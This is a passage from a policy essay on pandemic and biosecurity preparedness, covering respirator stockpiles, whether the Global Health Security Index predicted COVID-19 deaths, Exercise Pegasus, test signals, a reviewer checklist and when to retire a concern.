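Reusable respirators last longer than disposable masks, but estimates of their shelf life differ. Snyder-Beattie cites 20 years for one model, while the Federation of American Scientists gives ten years for a typical facepiece and five for its filters. With a ten-year life, a stock of 30 million would need 3 million new facepieces a year, costing $60 million to $120 million at current prices. Employers could keep the respirators at work and use them during flu outbreaks or wildfires, so that staff know where they are and how to wear them.

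Masks and filters also do not protect crops, livestock or wild species. Snyder-Beattie concedes that a mirror-bacteria disaster could destroy agriculture while people were still trying to protect themselves. There would be too few antibiotics to prevent this, since he estimates that the entire US output, including what farms use, would cover only about 10 percent of the American population. The only defence that also protects other species is preventing such an organism from being made, and in 2025 most of his programme's money went to prevention.

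The hardest objection is that the money could help people who are dying now. By late August 2026, the Bundibugyo response had received $333 million of the $518 million that African health authorities and WHO had asked for. The $185 million shortfall would buy 18.5 million respirators at $10 each, and these might sit in a warehouse for 20 years. Coefficient Giving funds both kinds of work, but smaller funders may have to choose. In 2026 it set aside $175 million for projects recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that says needs have grown since the aid cuts of 2025. Spending on a known disease is also much more certain to save lives than spending on a threat that may never appear.

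Supporters reply that some generic measures also reduce ordinary respiratory disease, so they can be worth buying even if no new threat arrives. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of an infected employee at up to $340 a day and that of a reusable respirator at about $3 a year. On those figures, respirators would pay for themselves if they prevented one day of sickness a year for every 113 workers. But respirators prevent flu only when worn, and few people will wear one all winter. The argument is stronger for air cleaning, which can run every day without anyone wearing anything, but the two care-home trials leave its everyday benefit unproven.

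## Testing whether the plan works

Nobody can test a plan for unforeseen threats against those threats, because a threat described in a test is no longer unforeseen. Waiting for experience does not help much either, since even ten years without a disaster cannot rule out a yearly chance of disaster as high as 26 percent. A reviewer can still test what the plan depends on, such as whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it. COVID-19 showed that checking whether an office or a stockpile exists, though easier, can be misleading.

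### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019 NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. It used public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and on their health systems, international commitments and political and social risks. The US came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. The US then reported more COVID-19 cases and deaths than any other country.

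Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six analyses from March to October 2020 that found worse outcomes in countries with higher scores on the index. Four of them reported correlations, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But poor countries often have young populations and leave many deaths unrecorded, so raw comparisons make them look more successful than they were.

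Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tried to correct for this. They estimated infections and deaths, including unreported ones, in 177 countries up to September 2021, and adjusted for factors such as age, altitude and income. Neither the GHS Index nor WHO's evaluation of countries' preparedness had a meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. But countries where more people trusted each other had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising it to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 40 percent of infections.

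Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023). Their team included people who work on the index. They compared estimated excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021 with the deaths each country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. Countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths before this adjustment for age but fewer after it, with a correlation of −0.39, and the link remained after an adjustment for income. But it disappeared when the team used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. The US ranked 41st of 57 rich countries on the adjusted measure.

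The correlation between index scores and death rates also depends on when it is measured. Goldschmidt found that across 20 European countries it went from +0.52 in mid-2020 to zero at the end of that year and −0.71 at the end of 2021. He thinks the early critics judged too soon. But income per person predicted excess deaths about as well as the index did. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, in 59 countries, but the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. The index may therefore have measured wealth and sound institutions more than preparation for a pandemic.

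Early in the pandemic, the GHS Index's publishers defended it in *The U.S. and COVID-19*, which points out that the top score never meant the US was adequately prepared. The country ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. The index had recorded these real weaknesses, but the overall ranking hid them. The publishers later acknowledged on the GHS Index website that the index "did not anticipate an inadequate response" by high-scoring countries.

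The GHS Index's later *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* gives two examples of American assets that failed in practice. The national stockpile of protective equipment had not recovered from the 2009 flu pandemic. World-class American laboratories were able to develop their own COVID-19 tests, but federal restrictions stopped them until 29 February 2020. An inspector could have confirmed that the stockpile and the laboratories existed and still missed both problems.

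### Replaying past surprises

In a replay, reviewers choose a danger that once surprised people, pick a date before anyone recognised it, and run today's procedure using only documents available on that date. For mirror bacteria, the file might contain the 2019 grant proposal and the 1992 warning. The reviewers then follow the proposal through the procedure to see who would have read it and whether anything would have prompted that person to call an immunologist.

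They also have to remove whatever officials have added since. For the US policy of July 2026, that means deleting the footnote on mirror organisms to see whether the general wording works without it.

Hindsight is the main weakness of this test, because reviewers who know the outcome will find the danger obvious. To reduce this problem, the organisers can disguise the cases and mix them with ordinary projects of the same age. Suppose they use five past surprises and 45 projects that caused no trouble. A panel that flags four of the surprises and five of the other projects is doing well. If it flags four of the surprises and 36 of the others, it is flagging 80 percent of each group and cannot tell them apart.

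Catching all five surprises would be only limited evidence that the procedure works. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, it could still miss up to 45 percent of similar surprises, and the next surprise may not be similar.

Analysts can test an outbreak detector on past events more strictly than they can test a human panel. They can remove every genome published after the chosen date from the software's database, then run stored sequencing data through it. Knowledge of what happened next won't affect the results, provided that nobody has adjusted the software to fit the case.

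### Exercises with a hidden scenario

An exercise tests whether people can make decisions together when they do not know what is coming. The largest recent example is Britain's Exercise Pegasus. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), it involved every government department and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. On three days in September and October 2025, players dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) explains that a team in Shetland tested the effects on a remote community by responding to "injects", new developments that organisers introduce during play.

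A government minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that about 6,000 professionals took part in each phase (Hansard, 2026). Lord Scriven, an opposition member, said that local emergency planners now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. Baroness Finn pointed out that participants had weeks to recover between phases, whereas a real pandemic would continue without a break.

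Pegasus also tested a fairly familiar kind of surprise. The virus was new but belonged to a known family, so it was closer to Disease X than to an unknown unknown.

The UK government has acted on some of what it learned. In its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, ministers say the exercise validated the Biothreats Radar, a system that combines information on outbreaks for 14 departments and agencies and is separate from the similarly named American proposal. Officials then used the system in the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. Early findings from Pegasus also informed a new pandemic strategy. In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the government promises services for mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of testing supplies and a review of data needs. But the strategy is explicitly not a pandemic response plan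 and does not assign operational roles.

It is harder to judge whether the UK government has fixed the main faults, because its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* schedules the exercise's full findings for winter 2026. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Live play ended in November 2025, so by that standard the report would have been due in February 2026. The government had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer, which is a fair reason to delay the full findings, but it could have published findings on the first three phases separately.

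In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* concluded that the government "appears complacent" about national emergencies in general. The committee considered current plans largely out of date because they deal with one crisis at a time.

An exercise for unforeseen threats should not even tell players which virus family is involved. They might receive only reports of unexplained illness and negative tests, some of them contradictory. The organisers do not need to work out how the imaginary organism would function, and leaving this out avoids inventing a real danger. People from outside the planning office should write the scenario, since the planners would tend to test what they had already thought of. Some scenarios should turn out to be false alarms, so that players also practise standing down.

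Ledesma and colleagues found no statistically clear link between a country's score for exercising its plans and its COVID-19 deaths. The score is based on public documents, which can more easily show that an exercise took place than whether anyone corrected the faults it exposed. Holding exercises is not enough, so the organisers should name someone to fix each fault and set a date for testing it again.

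### Sending harmless test signals

A test signal is a smaller, unannounced exercise. To test scientific early warning, an organiser could send an invented, harmless concern to the office that receives warnings. The sender should not be well known, because the office would probably answer a prominent scientist anyway. The organiser records how long the concern takes to get a reply, reach a qualified reader and lead to a decision.

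To test early warning of outbreaks, the organiser could add a marked, artificial record to a copy of the surveillance data and time how long the alert takes to reach the health officer with authority to act. If infections double every five days, a ten-day delay would let an outbreak quadruple. Nobody has to release or handle an organism for this test. According to its July 2026 progress report, Britain has run a related test, a first "in silico" (computer-based) exercise in detecting genetic engineering.

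Test signals are useful mainly because an organiser can repeat them. If 12 monthly signals all arrive, the true loss rate could still be as high as 22 percent. After 52 weekly signals without a loss, the upper limit is under 6 percent. These figures cover only the delivery of warnings, not whether a sensor would recognise an unfamiliar organism.

Tests can also do harm if staff assume that every strange alert is a drill. Staff should treat every such alert as real until a named controller, whom they can reach at any hour, tells them otherwise. The controller must stop the test before anyone warns the public, closes a building or alerts another country.

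### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer with only a few days can ask for documents that would be hard to produce if the plan existed only on paper.

| Question | What to ask for | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did people from outside disciplines examine the research? | The reviewers' names and fields | All of them work in the field under review |
| Who receives a scientific warning? | A named person, a deputy and a log of past warnings | There is only a general mailbox, or a test message goes unanswered |
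| Who can act on an outbreak alert? | The written authority, and a record of someone using it in an exercise | Players had to ring round to find out who could decide |
| When will someone decide whether to drop a concern? | A date, and the evidence that would justify dropping it | The date is blank, and the list of concerns has only ever grown |
| Who fixes the faults that exercises expose? | A list with names, deadlines and retest results | The same fault appears in two reports in a row |
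| Would the emergency equipment work? | Results of an unannounced check | Staff know how many masks they have but not when they expire |

Passing every item doesn't guarantee that a plan will work, but a plan that fails the second or third item is unlikely to work even against familiar threats.

### When to retire a concern

The fourth item on the checklist comes from a fair criticism by Alexander Titus, who thinks mirror life distracts from measurable threats. In The Connected Ideas Project's *The Mirror Life Problem*, he complains that experts move from one alarm to the next without checking whether the earlier ones were justified. He wants long-term tracking of risks and "exit ramps for outdated concerns". A list of threats that only grows will eventually take up all the available attention and money, and people will stop believing it.

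His evidence is weaker than his proposal. He notes that predictions of synthetic bioterrorism have not come true, but we would expect a decade or so without an attack if the yearly chance were low, and precautions may also have helped.

Suppose officials think a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real (the figures in this example are invented). If a year without harm is 99 percent likely even when the danger is real, a quiet year lowers their estimate only to 9.9 percent. Now suppose researchers can safely test an assumption the danger depends on. The test gives a reassuring result 95 percent of the time if the danger is not real and 30 percent of the time if it is. One reassuring result lowers the estimate from 10 percent to about 3.4 percent, and a second, independent one lowers it to about 1.1 percent.

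Officials could reasonably retire a concern in any of three situations:

- outside critics find a flaw in the argument, and the people who raised the concern cannot answer it
- independent and safe studies contradict an assumption that the danger depends on
- a tested defence has made the possible harm small, including harm to animals and plants if the concern covers them

If nobody is currently working towards a particular danger, officials can make the concern dormant, but they should record what would reopen it. Boredom, a change of minister or a lack of press coverage would not be good reasons for closing a concern.

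Officials can also drop the most expensive measures first. In the earlier example, the $500 billion pause is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1 percent. At 1.1 percent it is barely worth its cost, while the $5 billion pause is still easily justified. A file and a review date cost almost nothing, so officials can keep them long after both pauses have ended.

The removal of three *Brucella* species from the US select agent list shows that a government can drop a concern in an orderly way, though the process took almost five years. The researchers who pressed for the removal had useful knowledge but also an interest in the outcome, so someone without a stake should make the final decision. The people who first raised the concern should not decide either, since they may find it hard to admit they were wrong.
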